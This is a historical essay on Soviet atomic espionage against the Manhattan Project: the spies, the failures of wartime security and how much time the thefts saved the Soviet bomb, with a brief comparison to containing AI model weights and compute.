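# Atomic Espionage and the A.Q. Khan Network: What Two Thefts of Weapons Knowledge Suggest About Containing AI

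## What a guarded weapons secret consists of

Atomic espionage usually means the Soviet effort in the 1940s to get the design of the atomic bomb from the Manhattan Project, the American, British and Canadian programme that built the first ones. Three decades later, A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole designs for uranium-enriching machines from the Dutch side of URENCO, a British, Dutch and German company, and took them to Pakistan. A network around Khan later sold the technology to other states. Both cases bear on how long it takes others to acquire a dangerous capability held in one guarded place, a question that advanced AI has made current again.

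As soon as Americans had the bomb, they began asking how long another country would take to build one. Their answers, which the historian Gordin collected in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, ranged from two years to twenty to never. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project and knew more of its parts than anyone, gave three different ranges within three months in 1945, the last being 15 to 20 years. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz wrote in 1946 that it would take five years. According to Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, President Truman thought the Soviets would never build one. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb on 29 August 1949, a little over four years after the first American test on 16 July 1945, and even people who had guessed low were surprised.

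Gordin noticed that the people with the most access to secrets tended to expect the secret of the bomb to last longest, and so missed by the most. The forecasters went wrong partly because they had different things in mind. The physicists thought the secret was physics, and they knew from before the war that their Soviet colleagues were good at it. Groves, an engineer who had built the Pentagon, thought it lay in factories and logistics. Few of them said whether "having the bomb" meant knowing how to make one, running a reactor, testing a device or owning a stockpile. An estimate of how long a weapons secret will last has to begin with what the secret consists of, which is explicit knowledge, tacit knowledge and material means.

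### Fission, enrichment and plutonium

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission. When a neutron, a small particle found in atoms, strikes the nucleus of certain heavy atoms, the nucleus splits and releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. In a bomb, this chain reaction multiplies in an instant. "Fissile material" here means the two substances that bomb-makers use, highly enriched uranium and plutonium. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), names the shortage of such material as the main constraint on building nuclear weapons.

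Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238. Less than one per cent is uranium-235, the isotope a uranium bomb needs. The two are chemically identical, so ordinary chemical processes cannot separate them. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235, modestly for reactor fuel and much further for weapons. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts the cost of separating the isotopes at about 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget.

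A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed, which separates the lighter uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. One machine achieves little. A plant links many in stages to enrich the uranium gradually, as WTOP's *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran’s nuclear program faces scrutiny* (2026) explains. American, British and Soviet scientists all tried centrifuges during the war and gave up. Small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States made them work afterwards, and Ord rates them about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. Centrifuges also enrich fuel for nuclear power stations, and the owner of a fuel plant can reconfigure it to produce weapons material, which is how a civilian company came to hold technology that a weapons programme wanted.

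Plutonium is made in a reactor, which turns some of its uranium-238 into plutonium. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can separate it out, which is easier than enrichment. The harder problem is designing the bomb. Highly enriched uranium will explode in a fairly simple bomb that fires one piece of it into another, but plutonium needs an implosion design, in which explosives around the material squeeze it inwards. Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory in New Mexico, worked out the design that the Americans tested in July 1945 and used on Nagasaki that August. The first Soviet bomb was a copy of it.

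### Designs, skills and means

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, by the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), brought the distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge into the study of nuclear weapons. They define explicit knowledge as "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols" (quoted in Carrigan's *Learning to build the bomb*, 2007). People can therefore store it, copy it and give it to strangers. It includes drawings, measurements and findings about which approaches work. Such findings can be brief but very valuable. In an example from Ord, British and German scientists both mismeasured how well graphite would work in a reactor. The Americans later told the British about the mistake, but the Germans never found it and had to rely on heavy water, a scarce material whose main source was a single plant in Norway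 that the Allies kept sabotaging.

The shortest piece of explicit knowledge was that an atomic bomb could be made. Governments had hesitated to pay for a programme that might fail, but after Hiroshima they all knew, without any spying, that one could succeed. On 12 August 1945 the American government published much more in the Smyth Report, an official account that described isotope separation, reactors and plutonium production but left out implosion. So within a week of Hiroshima, the United States was guarding only part of the explicit knowledge needed to build a bomb.

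Tacit knowledge, in the same pair of definitions, is "knowledge that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". People gain it by doing the work or by working beside someone who has done it. The usual example is riding a bicycle, which MacKenzie and Spinardi use in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article of the same year. Most people can ride, but few can say how, and nobody teaches a child with a list of instructions. Carrigan gives an example from Iran's enrichment programme, whose engineers had all the materials they needed and plenty of information about centrifuges. Many of their machines still went out of balance and destroyed themselves. The engineers eventually traced the fault to the way technicians handled the parts during assembly, after losing a number of machines and probably weeks of work.

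That example fits the definition a little awkwardly, because the remedy can be written in one sentence, though nobody had written it down for the Iranians. The words "has not been (and perhaps cannot be)" cover both this kind of knowledge and the kind in the bicycle example. A thief can learn the first kind from a careful engineer's notebook, but to get the second, the thief has to practise or bring in someone who already has the skill. The boundary between the two also shifts over time. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis gives the example of a standard method of copying DNA that at first worked only for technicians with "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine that does it.

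Material means are what neither kind of knowledge can replace: fissile material, the uranium to make it, factories, electricity, labour and money. By Ord's figures, the American programme cost $1.83 billion, took about 0.4 per cent of the country's output in its peak year and employed some 125,000 people at its height. Los Alamos, where the design secrets were, accounted for 4 per cent of the cost, and all the scientific work together for 8 per cent. Ord warns against reading these shares as a measure of difficulty, since first-rate physicists were scarce and no budget could have produced more of them in time. Uranium also seemed scarce. A trust under Groves controlled 97 per cent of the world's known supply, according to Gordin, though prospectors soon showed that the metal is fairly common.

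Groves trusted this third part so completely that he wrote in 1948 that the Soviets would need at least a decade to build a bomb, even if America had sent them the complete blueprints on the day Japan surrendered. They tested one about fourteen months after he wrote this. Walter Carpenter, one of the industrialists Groves had relied on, made a better estimate. He was president of DuPont, which had built the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State. According to minutes reported by Houghton, he said in June 1945 that the Soviets would need "at least four or five years" to build such a plant if they already had the basic plans. In Gordin's reading, Groves had failed to account for Stalin, who could force a ruined economy to serve the project regardless of the harm to civilians.

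Someone who steals documents gets the explicit knowledge but still has to find the other two parts of the secret. Thefts can include a little more than documents, though. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist in Canada, gave the Soviets small samples of purified uranium along with his documents, and Khan himself went to Pakistan, bringing whatever skill he had picked up.

### Containment time and time saved by theft

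Containment time is the period between the first holder's success and a second party gaining the same capability. For the atomic bomb, it was four years and six weeks, measured from the first American test to the first Soviet test. Containment time doesn't measure when the information leaked. Soviet intelligence learned of the Western research in September 1941, before any bomb existed, but the United States remained the only country with the bomb until 1949.

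Time saved by theft is the gap between when the thief succeeded and when it would have succeeded unaided. It is easy to confuse with containment time. In an invented example, Arvia finishes a new weapon in January 2000. Its neighbour Borland has been working on the same weapon for years and would finish on its own in January 2002. Borland's agents steal the plans, and it finishes in October 2001. Containment lasted only 21 months, but the theft saved Borland just three. Carland has few engineers and no programme, and would need until 2030 by itself. It steals the same plans and finishes in 2012. Containment lasted twelve years against Carland, but the theft saved it eighteen. Judging the two thefts by how soon the copy appeared would wrongly suggest that Borland's saved more time.

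Time saved is hard to measure because nobody knows when a programme would have succeeded without the stolen papers. Historians have to infer that date from where the programme was stuck when the papers arrived and from how long other countries took. Ord reports that estimates for the Soviet bomb often fall between one and two years saved, though nobody can know for sure. If that is right, the American monopoly would have lasted five or six years without the spies, and most of its actual length had nothing to do with how well Los Alamos kept its secrets. Several British scientists had worked on the American bomb, so Britain had a good part of the explicit knowledge and some of the tacit knowledge, but it still did not test its own bomb until 1952.

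### The counterparts in AI

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists data, algorithms and computing power as the three technical inputs to an AI system, alongside the skilled people who combine them. Research ideas (algorithms, training methods and findings about what works) are explicit knowledge, while skilled staff hold the tacit knowledge. Compute, meaning the specialised chips and the electricity to run them, plays roughly the role that fissile material and industry played in a weapons programme. The paper describes the chips as physical goods from a very concentrated supply chain, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share. Model weights, the numbers that training produces, fit this comparison less well. Anyone with the file and enough compute can run the model, whereas a weapons programme had no finished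 product that a thief could copy like a document. The Soviets still had to make their own plutonium after they had the drawings. A thief with the weights skips the training, which takes the most compute, and needs only the chips to run the model, though he can't learn from the file how to train the next one.

Two further terms have no close parallel in the nuclear cases. Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer asks an existing model a great many questions and trains a new model to give similar answers. The new model gains some of the existing model's abilities, although its developer never sees the existing model's weights and may have had only a customer's access. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, so its developer has deliberately given up containing it. If it performs as well as a model that another company guards, then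 that level of ability is also available to everyone with the chips to run the open-weight model.

"The same capability" is harder to define for an AI model than for a bomb, which either explodes or does not. Two models can score about the same on one test and very differently on another, so a containment time for AI always depends on the test used.

### Dates of the two cases

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
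| December 1938 | The German chemist Otto Hahn discovers fission in uranium. |
| September 1941 | Soviet intelligence receives a summary of British research on the bomb. |
| September 1942 | Groves takes charge of the American project, and it receives top priority. |
| June 1945 | Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gives the Soviets a description of the implosion design. This is MacKenzie and Spinardi's date; Ord places the detailed description in October. |
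| 16 July 1945 | The United States tests the first atomic bomb. |
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first bomb. |
| December 1975 | Khan leaves the Netherlands for Pakistan. |
| 1982 | China gives Pakistan a bomb blueprint and highly enriched uranium, according to news reports that Dennis cites with caution. |
| 1987 | Khan's associates agree to sell centrifuge technology to Iran. |
| May 1998 | Pakistan carries out its first nuclear tests. |
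| February 2004 | Khan admits on Pakistani television to passing on nuclear technology. |

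## 1941 to 1945: how the bomb's secrets reached Moscow

The first leak came from London, almost a year before the US Army set up the Manhattan Project. In 1941 a British committee reported that a uranium bomb was feasible, and its findings reached Lord Hankey, a minister who oversaw the early British programme. His private secretary, John Cairncross, had been a Soviet agent since the mid-1930s. Soviet intelligence learned of the British plans in September 1941, probably from Cairncross, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a US Department of Energy history. Cairncross later admitted to spying but denied passing on anything about the bomb. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*, KGB files that Russia opened in the late 1990s identify him as the source of secret British documents on atomic energy.

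Both the GRU, the Soviet military intelligence service, and the civilian service later called the KGB were collecting this material. In late 1941 a communist doctor in New York told the KGB that the Nobel laureate Harold Urey was about to visit London to discuss an enormously powerful explosive. The doctor had heard this from a physicist friend at Columbia University who was only gossiping, but Cairncross reported the same visit from London. The historian John Earl Haynes tells this story in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes’s Interview*. In April 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgii Flerov, wrote to Stalin that British and American papers on fission had stopped appearing. He correctly inferred that the scientists had stopped publishing to protect the secret.

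Moscow made the bomb a priority for its New York station and sent a list of American scientists to approach, but the KGB recruited none of them. For the next two years it learned about the American project mostly through Britain, because Britain and the United States were exchanging results.

### Klaus Fuchs and his courier

Klaus Fuchs, the most valuable spy, was born in Germany in 1911, joined the Communist Party as a student and fled to England in 1933, where he became a very good theoretical physicist. During the war the British interned him in Canada as an enemy national, then brought him back and cleared him for atomic research. By 1941 the British knew that Gestapo reports named him as a communist, but they had no way of checking, according to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by the staff of the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Fuchs approached the Soviets himself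 in late 1941, soon after he learned what he was working on.

The GRU ran Fuchs as an agent in Britain. In late 1943 he sailed to New York with a delegation of British scientists, and the GRU handed him over to the KGB with instructions for a first meeting. Fuchs was to carry a book and a tennis ball, and his contact was to wear gloves and hold a third glove in his hand. KGB officers complained among themselves that they could not think of a dumber arrangement, but it worked, and in February 1944 Fuchs met Harry Gold, a Philadelphia chemist who had been carrying stolen industrial information to the Soviets since 1935.

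The Soviets needed a courier such as Gold because American agents might be watching both the weapons scientists and the Soviet officials, and a meeting between them would have stood out. Gold attracted no attention, and he could understand what a scientist told him. He took little money and had only mild sympathy for the Soviet Union. In *Why spy?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2015) attributes Gold's spying to a need for friendship and approval, which his handlers gave him.

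In New York Fuchs worked on gaseous diffusion, one of several enrichment methods the project was trying and the one the United States kept after the war. He was one of three Britons with complete access to the research at Columbia. He also advised Kellex, the company designing the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and worked out the theory of its control system. In August 1944 the project moved him to Los Alamos, and the KGB lost contact with him. Gold had already missed some meetings because he was overworked, and then Fuchs failed to appear. They regained contact several months later, when Fuchs visited his sister. From then on Gold travelled to New Mexico to collect papers.

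The project's main internal defence was compartmentalisation, which meant telling people only what they needed to know for their own task. A large share of its workers did not know they were helping to make a bomb. Los Alamos made an important exception for its scientific staff. *Oscar Seborer* (Carr, 2020), an article about another spy by the laboratory's historian, explains that they had wider access than the technicians and could attend meetings that cut across the divisions. This access was especially useful to theorists, because predicting how an implosion would behave required results from people who worked with explosives, metals and measuring instruments. Fuchs knew at least something about the work of every major part of the laboratory, and his colleagues included Hans Bethe and the mathematician John von Neumann.

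He had also crossed the larger barrier between sites. Most specialists in enrichment or weapon design knew little about the other field. Fuchs had worked on both, which Carr calls nearly unique among senior researchers. A cable that Moscow sent to New York on 10 April 1945, which American codebreakers later read in the Venona project, discusses material from him on electromagnetic enrichment, a different method from the one he had worked on at Columbia.

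Fuchs spied out of conviction. He accepted some money for expenses, but too little to explain the risk, and the Soviets routinely pressed money on their agents to compromise them. In a confession dated 27 January 1950 he described keeping two compartments in his mind, one for friendships and the other for spying, and called this "a controlled schizophrenia". The confession is good evidence of how he saw himself, though he gave it under investigation and played down what he had passed on from England after the war. It astonished his colleagues at Los Alamos, who had known him as a hard worker who was unusually careful about the security rules. He served nine years of a 14-year sentence and spent the rest of his life in East Germany.

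### Hall, Greenglass and the value of a second source

Theodore Hall graduated from Harvard at 18 and became the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, where he worked on experiments for the implosion bomb. In October 1944, aged 19 and on leave in New York, he went looking for Soviet intelligence, which took some effort because he could not simply ask at the consulate. His former Harvard roommate, Saville Sax, became his first courier. That December Hall delivered an account of progress on the plutonium bomb, which was probably the first secret to reach the Soviets from Los Alamos itself, according to Smithsonian magazine. A Venona cable of 26 May 1945 shows that he also reported on methods of enriching uranium. In August 1945 a second courier, Lona Cohen, got his papers through a police search at a railway station by hiding them under the tissues in a tissue box.

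Hall said in old age that he had wanted to prevent an American monopoly. Wellerstein is suspicious of this explanation, because a balance of power was easier to invoke in 1997 than in 1944, and he suspects that a clever teenager's ego had a lot to do with it. But Hall gave a similar explanation when he volunteered, according to an extract from KGB files that Alexander Vassiliev, a journalist and former KGB officer, copied into his notebooks in the 1990s. The extract reports Hall saying that only the Soviet Union could be trusted with such a weapon, and that he did not want the country to become "a power subjected to blackmail" at a peace conference. He was therefore already concerned about the balance of power in 1944, though he also expressed a faith in the Soviet Union that his later statement left out. Hall was never charged. He became a biophysicist in Britain and died in 1999.

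David Greenglass was a machinist from New York who had joined the Young Communist League at 16. The Army drafted him and, by chance, sent his unit to Los Alamos in 1944. He made moulds for the explosive part of the implosion bomb there, and didn't know what it was for until his wife, Ruth, told him. She had heard from his sister Ethel and Ethel's husband, Julius Rosenberg. Julius ran a ring of engineers spying for the KGB and knew from his Soviet contacts what a secret project in New Mexico must be. Greenglass supplied sketches, written descriptions and a list of people at the laboratory who might also be willing to spy.

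A Soviet official asked Greenglass for a formula concerning the explosives, but he was not a scientist and could not provide it. When Gold later offered to visit him again during a trip to see Fuchs, Gold's Soviet superior said it was not worth the trouble. Greenglass took $850 during the war, and the congressional committee thought money may have been a real motive only in his case. Greenglass himself said he was "young, stupid, and immature" but "a good Communist". He was sentenced to 15 years in prison and died in 2014.

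Greenglass and Hall were still useful to Moscow because they made Fuchs easier to believe. An intelligence service with one source cannot easily tell whether he is exaggerating, has misunderstood something or is passing on false material for the other side. At Los Alamos the Soviets had a senior theorist, a junior physicist and a machinist reporting on the same bomb from different positions. None of the three knew that the others were spying, so they could not have agreed on a story. Hall and Fuchs also used different couriers. If both described the same design, it could be a deception only if American counterintelligence had planted matching falsehoods on two physicists, one of whom knew most of what went on in the laboratory. The men in charge of the Soviet project had reason to think they could be killed if the first test failed, so a second source was very valuable to them even when his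 reports contained nothing new.

### May, Pontecorvo, Koval and Seborer

The evidence about the remaining spies varies more in strength. Alan Nunn May certainly spied, because he confessed. He was a British physicist and communist who joined the Anglo-Canadian team in Montreal in January 1943. He made several visits to the Chicago laboratory that had done the early work on reactors, and met Groves during one of them. Soviet officers from the embassy in Ottawa already knew his politics and his job when they sought him out. In 1945 he gave them the uranium samples and a general report on what he knew of the project.

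We can only infer what the report contained. May said it was mostly material that was about to be published anyway. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy replied that he had known far more than anyone had published even by 1951, and that it was prudent to assume he had told the Soviets nearly everything he knew. That assumption may have been sensible for assessing the damage to security, but it is not evidence of what he wrote. May was sentenced to ten years.

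The committee ranked Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born reactor physicist on the same team, second only to Fuchs, mainly because he knew a lot and had vanished behind the Iron Curtain with his family in September 1950. It conceded, though, that he might not have passed on anything before he left. OSTI states flatly that he spied in Canada, but Pontecorvo denied it for the rest of his life.

George Koval was probably the only trained Soviet agent among them. He was born in America to communist parents, who took the family to a Jewish settlement in Siberia in the early 1930s. He studied engineering in Moscow, where the GRU recruited him, and returned to the United States under his own name. The Army drafted him and, because he scored well on technical tests, put him in the Special Engineer Detachment, the unit that supplied the project with technically trained soldiers. He worked on radiation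 safety at Oak Ridge and then at a plant in Ohio until 1946. Later in the decade the GRU brought him back to Moscow. The FBI learned only years afterwards that he had been a Soviet agent.

Koval's career is reasonably clear, and his postings would have let him visit places that most employees never saw, but they do not establish what he passed on. Haynes warned in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History interview that historians know almost nothing about GRU operations in this period, and that he was unsure how much of Koval's story was reliable.

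Oscar Seborer was not publicly accused of spying for the Soviets until 2019. The Army had sent him, an electrical engineering student from New York, to Oak Ridge and then, in December 1944, to Los Alamos. There he worked in a group that developed the circuit for firing the bomb's detonators, and he helped monitor the first test. In 1951 he left the country with his brother, his brother's wife and her mother, and they ended up in Moscow, where he died in 2015.

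The FBI first heard about Oscar Seborer from Jack Childs, a senior American communist who was secretly its informant. In 1955 Isidore Needleman, a lawyer who had worked for the Soviet trading company Amtorg, told Childs that Oscar had been "in New Mexico—you know what I mean". An FBI microphone in Needleman's office confirmed that conversation. Two months later, according to Childs, Needleman wrote next to Seborer's name, "He handed over to them the formula for the 'A' bomb," and then burned the paper. Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, found both reports in declassified FBI files. The second report is more damaging, but a microphone could not pick up a written note, so Childs is the only source for its wording. Needleman, who was not a scientist, may not have known what the "formula" was.

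The Vassiliev notebooks independently mention a KGB source at Los Alamos, code-named GODSEND, who belonged to a group that included three brothers and a lawyer from Amtorg. The notebooks never give his name, and Venona contains nothing about the group. The Seborers fit the description so well that the identification is hard to doubt.

What Seborer stole is much less clear. In January 2020 the *New York Times* reported that he probably knew more than the other three spies at Los Alamos and had played a crucial role in the Soviet copy of the bomb. Carr searched the laboratory's records and found no evidence of what he had taken. As a technician, Seborer would have known the firing circuit, some measuring techniques and perhaps a little about assembling weapons, but nothing about making plutonium. Carr ranks him about level with Greenglass. That ranking is also inferred from his access, and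 a determined spy might have seen more than the rules allowed. But the rules are on record, and nobody has produced a document to support the newspaper's claim.

### How much, and from how few

The usual estimate of what the Soviets received, about 10,000 pages of technical material, comes from *Spies*, a 2009 book by Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev that draws on Vassiliev's notebooks. The figure may be incomplete, because historians have seen far less of the GRU's records than of the KGB's. Besides ideas, the Soviets got measurements, plant drawings and results from methods that had failed. Some of the drawings came from Russell McNutt, a civil engineer who helped Kellex design the diffusion plant. The KGB wanted him to move to Oak Ridge, but he had invested in a summer resort in New York State and refused to go.

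Spies made up less than 0.1 per cent of the project's staff, though this is an estimate because nobody counted them. The joint committee estimated that about 200,000 people took part in the American, British and Canadian work. Historians can name about ten who spied or probably did, and the Soviet records contain a few more code names that nobody has matched to a person. In the summer of 1944, a stranger also left a packet of secret documents at the Soviet consulate in New York, and the KGB never found out who he was. Even if there were ten times as many spies as historians can name, they would have made up about 0.05 per cent of the staff.

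That percentage understates the problem, because most of the 200,000 had nothing worth stealing. The committee thought that only a few hundred people could have given the Soviets "sweeping data of vital significance", and it counted Fuchs, May, Pontecorvo and Greenglass among them. Hall, whom it did not know about, makes five. If "a few hundred" means 300 to 500, and if Pontecorvo was a spy, then one to two per cent of that group were spies.

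### Why the security system missed them

Groves's security officers listened to telephone calls and opened letters, but Wellerstein points out that they did not catch a single spy at Los Alamos. They and the FBI did better elsewhere. The FBI followed a GRU officer to a meeting with Clarence Hiskey, a chemist on the project in Chicago, and the Army called Hiskey, a reserve officer, to active duty and posted him to rural Canada for the rest of the war. Joseph Weinberg, a physicist at Berkeley, lost his place on the project after he offered his notes to a Communist Party organiser whose house the FBI had bugged. In both cases investigators were watching the people who received the secrets. That method could not find Fuchs, because his only regular contact in America was a Philadelphia chemist they were not watching.

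Catching Soviet spies was also a low priority. The United States was at war with Germany and feared a German bomb, so counterintelligence ranked German espionage first, Japanese and Italian next, and Soviet fourth. No German or Japanese agent is known to have got into the project, which was the result Groves most wanted. But hiding the project from the Axis meant hiding its existence, which any worker could have revealed. Security officers therefore spread their effort over everyone, when closer checks on the few hundred who knew most would have done more against the Soviets. Groves was also hiding the project from Congress. *Restricted Data*, Wellerstein's 2021 history of nuclear secrecy, describes Groves's fear that politicians would discover the enormous budget and cut it off, or put him through hostile investigations after the war.

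The FBI had the most experience of Soviet espionage but little part in any of this. According to its file on Fuchs, it agreed in April 1943 not to investigate anyone connected with the bomb unless military intelligence asked it to. The FBI and military intelligence told each other so little that their surveillance teams once collided in the doorway of a San Francisco restaurant, after both had followed the same chemist to lunch with a Soviet diplomat. The file also shows that the project gave the FBI Fuchs's name in March 1944, after the FBI asked who was in the British mission, and reported his move to Los Alamos that August. The project never asked for an investigation of him.

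The Americans didn't ask about Fuchs because the British had vouched for him. Groves had been assured that British security had cleared every member of the mission, and the Americans thought it improper to ask a sovereign ally how. Fuchs's clearance was based on a check that had left the Gestapo reports unresolved. Officials kept up this practice even after May's arrest in early 1946 showed that a British clearance could be wrong. In October 1947 the British requested access for Fuchs for another visit to the United States, and the Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over from the Manhattan Project, granted it in just over two weeks.

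Stricter vetting would probably have excluded scientists the project needed. The American scientists were nearly unanimous that they could not have finished the bomb in time without their British and Canadian colleagues, and OSTI notes that many physicists had belonged to the American Communist Party before the war. A communist past was also an unreliable sign of spying. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had communist friends and students, and the KGB tried to recruit him from 1941 to 1945. He refused every time, and he told Army security about an approach made through one of his friends. A rule against communist associations would have excluded Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass, but it would probably have excluded Oppenheimer too. OSTI concludes that the project could hardly have kept Soviet spies out altogether. That seems right for the project as a whole but is less convincing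 for Fuchs, since the British had a specific warning about him and the Americans never asked whether there was one.

After the war, Groves told Congress that his system had been designed mainly to stop leaks and indiscretions, rather than to root out disloyalty. This was a convenient claim by then, but it fits what the system did. Compartments are meant to limit how much a careless person can give away, and they limited disloyal technicians in the same way. Greenglass could not supply the formula, and Seborer probably never saw one. The compartments did little to stop Fuchs, because his work required him to know what was in most of them.

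## 1945 to 1949: what the Soviet programme did with the stolen designs

The Soviet Union started work on an atomic bomb in 1940, again in 1943 and, in earnest, in 1945, Gordin told the Carnegie Council (2010). Much of the stolen material arrived before the 1945 start, and for years the Soviet leaders did little with it. In 1942 Stalin was deciding whether to resume nuclear research, which had lost its priority when Germany invaded. The government consulted several scientists but did not tell them about the intelligence, according to The New York Review of Books. Stalin went ahead on a small scale, and in 1943 the programme had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff, by Ord's count.

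Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, read the intelligence but could not tell his colleagues that it existed. He passed it on by proposing promising lines of research and dropping ideas into meetings and seminars, and the others did the research themselves. The historian David Holloway gives this account in an article by the Carnegie Corporation (1995). The work went too slowly for Kurchatov. Stalin and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police and foreign intelligence, knew a good deal about the Manhattan Project by 1945 but felt no urgency. A KGB officer later attributed this to Beria's doubts.

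At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new and very destructive bomb, without saying that it was atomic. Stalin showed no interest, and the Americans assumed he had not understood. Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues (2011) point out in *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* that Stalin had known about the American project for longer than Truman had. But the Soviet project became enormous only after Hiroshima.

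### How Beria and Kurchatov used the papers

Beria directed the enlarged project, and Kurchatov remained its scientific head. Only these two saw all the intelligence. The heads of the largest laboratories and their deputies could see some of it, but had to sign a statement that they had read it and would not share it. Few risked breaking a promise to Beria. Most Soviet physicists therefore believed they had built the bomb on their own. They took the stories about espionage for American propaganda, and the truth shocked them when it came out in the late 1980s.

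Stalin wanted the project to follow the American route as closely as possible. Gordin quotes his reasons in *Red Cloud at Dawn*, a 2009 history of the American atomic monopoly: it would be the "fastest" and "most reliable" way. A copy of a bomb that had already exploded was less likely to fail than a new design, even a better one. But Beria could not be sure that the stolen papers described that bomb, even with more than one spy reporting on it, so his staff checked every item two or three times, and he set up parallel laboratories to help with this. A separate group of German scientists, recruited in occupied Germany in the summer of 1945, worked on the bomb as a backup and had almost no contact with the Soviet teams.

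The papers were also hard to use because they were in English, often out of date, and limited to the files a spy could reach. Gordin counts about 1,000 of the roughly 10,000 pages as very pertinent. He also says that none of them gave a scale, so Soviet engineers could not tell how big the factories had to be, and that Fuchs and Hall explained the basic idea of implosion without any formulas. These claims are hard to accept in full, because the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy reported that Fuchs had sent "extensive quantitative data" on both the Los Alamos work and the Oak Ridge diffusion process, and Ord describes his account of the implosion bomb as very detailed. Gordin may be right about the plant drawings, but the Soviets seem to have had numbers for the bomb itself, which they still had to confirm.

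The most valuable single piece of information was that a gun-type bomb, the simpler design used for uranium, would not work with plutonium. Fuchs and Hall each told the Soviets this. Without their warning, a Soviet team might have spent years designing a gun-type bomb for plutonium while others built the reactor to produce it.

### What the Smyth Report added

The Americans published the Smyth Report three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Groves wanted a clear line between what his former employees could and could not discuss. He was willing to release anything that a well-equipped laboratory could work out for itself within one to two years, so a published fact could save a rival up to two years of work. Leo Szilard, the physicist who had first thought of a nuclear chain reaction, complained that the report "clearly indicates the road" other nations would have to take.

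Historians disagree about how much openly published American reports helped the Soviet programme. Ord thinks they were of relatively little use to the Soviets, who already knew most of what they contained and used them mainly to confirm what their spies had sent. A review of Gordin's book in the Jackson Free Press ranks them as the Soviets' greatest help, ahead of the spies. The historian Barton Bernstein, one of the reviewers in Schweber and colleagues, finds the effect still unclear because much of the Soviet record remains secret.

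Ord and Gordin seem to have different readers of the Smyth Report in mind. Kurchatov learned little from it, but the thousands of engineers and factory workers who joined the project after 1945 knew almost nothing about the subject. The Soviets translated the report and distributed it widely, and in Gordin's account they used it as a training manual and a checklist of problems to solve. The stolen papers couldn't serve those purposes because Beria would never have shown them to these workers.

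Soviet readers also learned something from the Smyth Report that Groves's staff had meant to leave out. The first edition contained a sentence about a problem in running reactors, which the staff removed from the second edition. Within months the Soviets had compared the two editions sentence by sentence, noticed the omission and realised that the problem was important.

### Uranium and the plutonium route

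The stolen documents gave the Soviets neither uranium nor a reactor. Gordin concludes that Groves had been right about the obstacles. The shortage of uranium, the ruined heavy industry and the needs of civilians slowed the Soviets most. The physics was less of an obstacle because their physicists had begun work on it during the war. Stalin took industrial plant from Central and Eastern Europe for the chemical side of the project and sent prospectors across Central Asia to look for ore.

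During the war Kurchatov had asked the Americans for 16 tons of uranium compounds under Lend-Lease, the programme that sent American supplies to the Allies. Groves feared that a refusal would reveal his own project, so he sent about half a ton and a small amount of uranium metal. The shipment helped Kurchatov with his experiments, but it did not keep the American project secret, because Stalin already knew about it.

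In early 1945 a spy, probably the British diplomat Donald Maclean, reported that the United States and Britain were cornering the world's uranium. When Germany collapsed, the Americans and the Soviets raced to get its stocks. Ord reports Kurchatov's estimate that the uranium the Soviets found there let them start their first plutonium reactor about a year earlier. The lower estimates of the time saved by all the atomic spies together are also about a year.

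Stolen knowledge also made Western control of good ore less effective. By March 1943 the Soviets had learned from intelligence that a reactor running on unenriched uranium would produce plutonium, and that plutonium would work in a bomb. Gordin argues in *Red Cloud at Dawn* that their low-grade ore was good enough for this purpose, whereas enriching it for a uranium bomb would have cost more and taken longer. The Soviets could therefore build their first bomb without enrichment, the most expensive part of the American programme.

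The plutonium route did not reduce the Soviets' need for uranium, though. By Ord's figures, the American plutonium programme used far more natural uranium per bomb than a uranium bomb required. The German stocks mattered so much because the first Soviet reactor needed a lot of uranium before it could start. Groves's monopoly would have delayed the Soviets on either route, and the spies helped them choose the one that avoided the harder industrial problem.

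### How much time the theft saved

The first Soviet test came 49 months after the first American one. Estimates of how much time the spies had saved the Soviets began within a year of Fuchs's imprisonment. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by between one and two years. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950) reported this estimate without any supporting calculation, though Dean did say that only about 150 people in the United States would know how to make the bomb, and that Fuchs "knew all about it".

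In April 1951 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated that Fuchs, Pontecorvo, May and Greenglass had together saved the Soviet programme at least 18 months. As a check, it considered the reverse case and thought the American project would also be at least 18 months further on if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviets knew by the end of 1945. Most of the saving came from avoiding false leads. The committee's main example was enrichment, for which the Americans had built three plants using three processes before they settled on gaseous diffusion, the process Fuchs had worked on.

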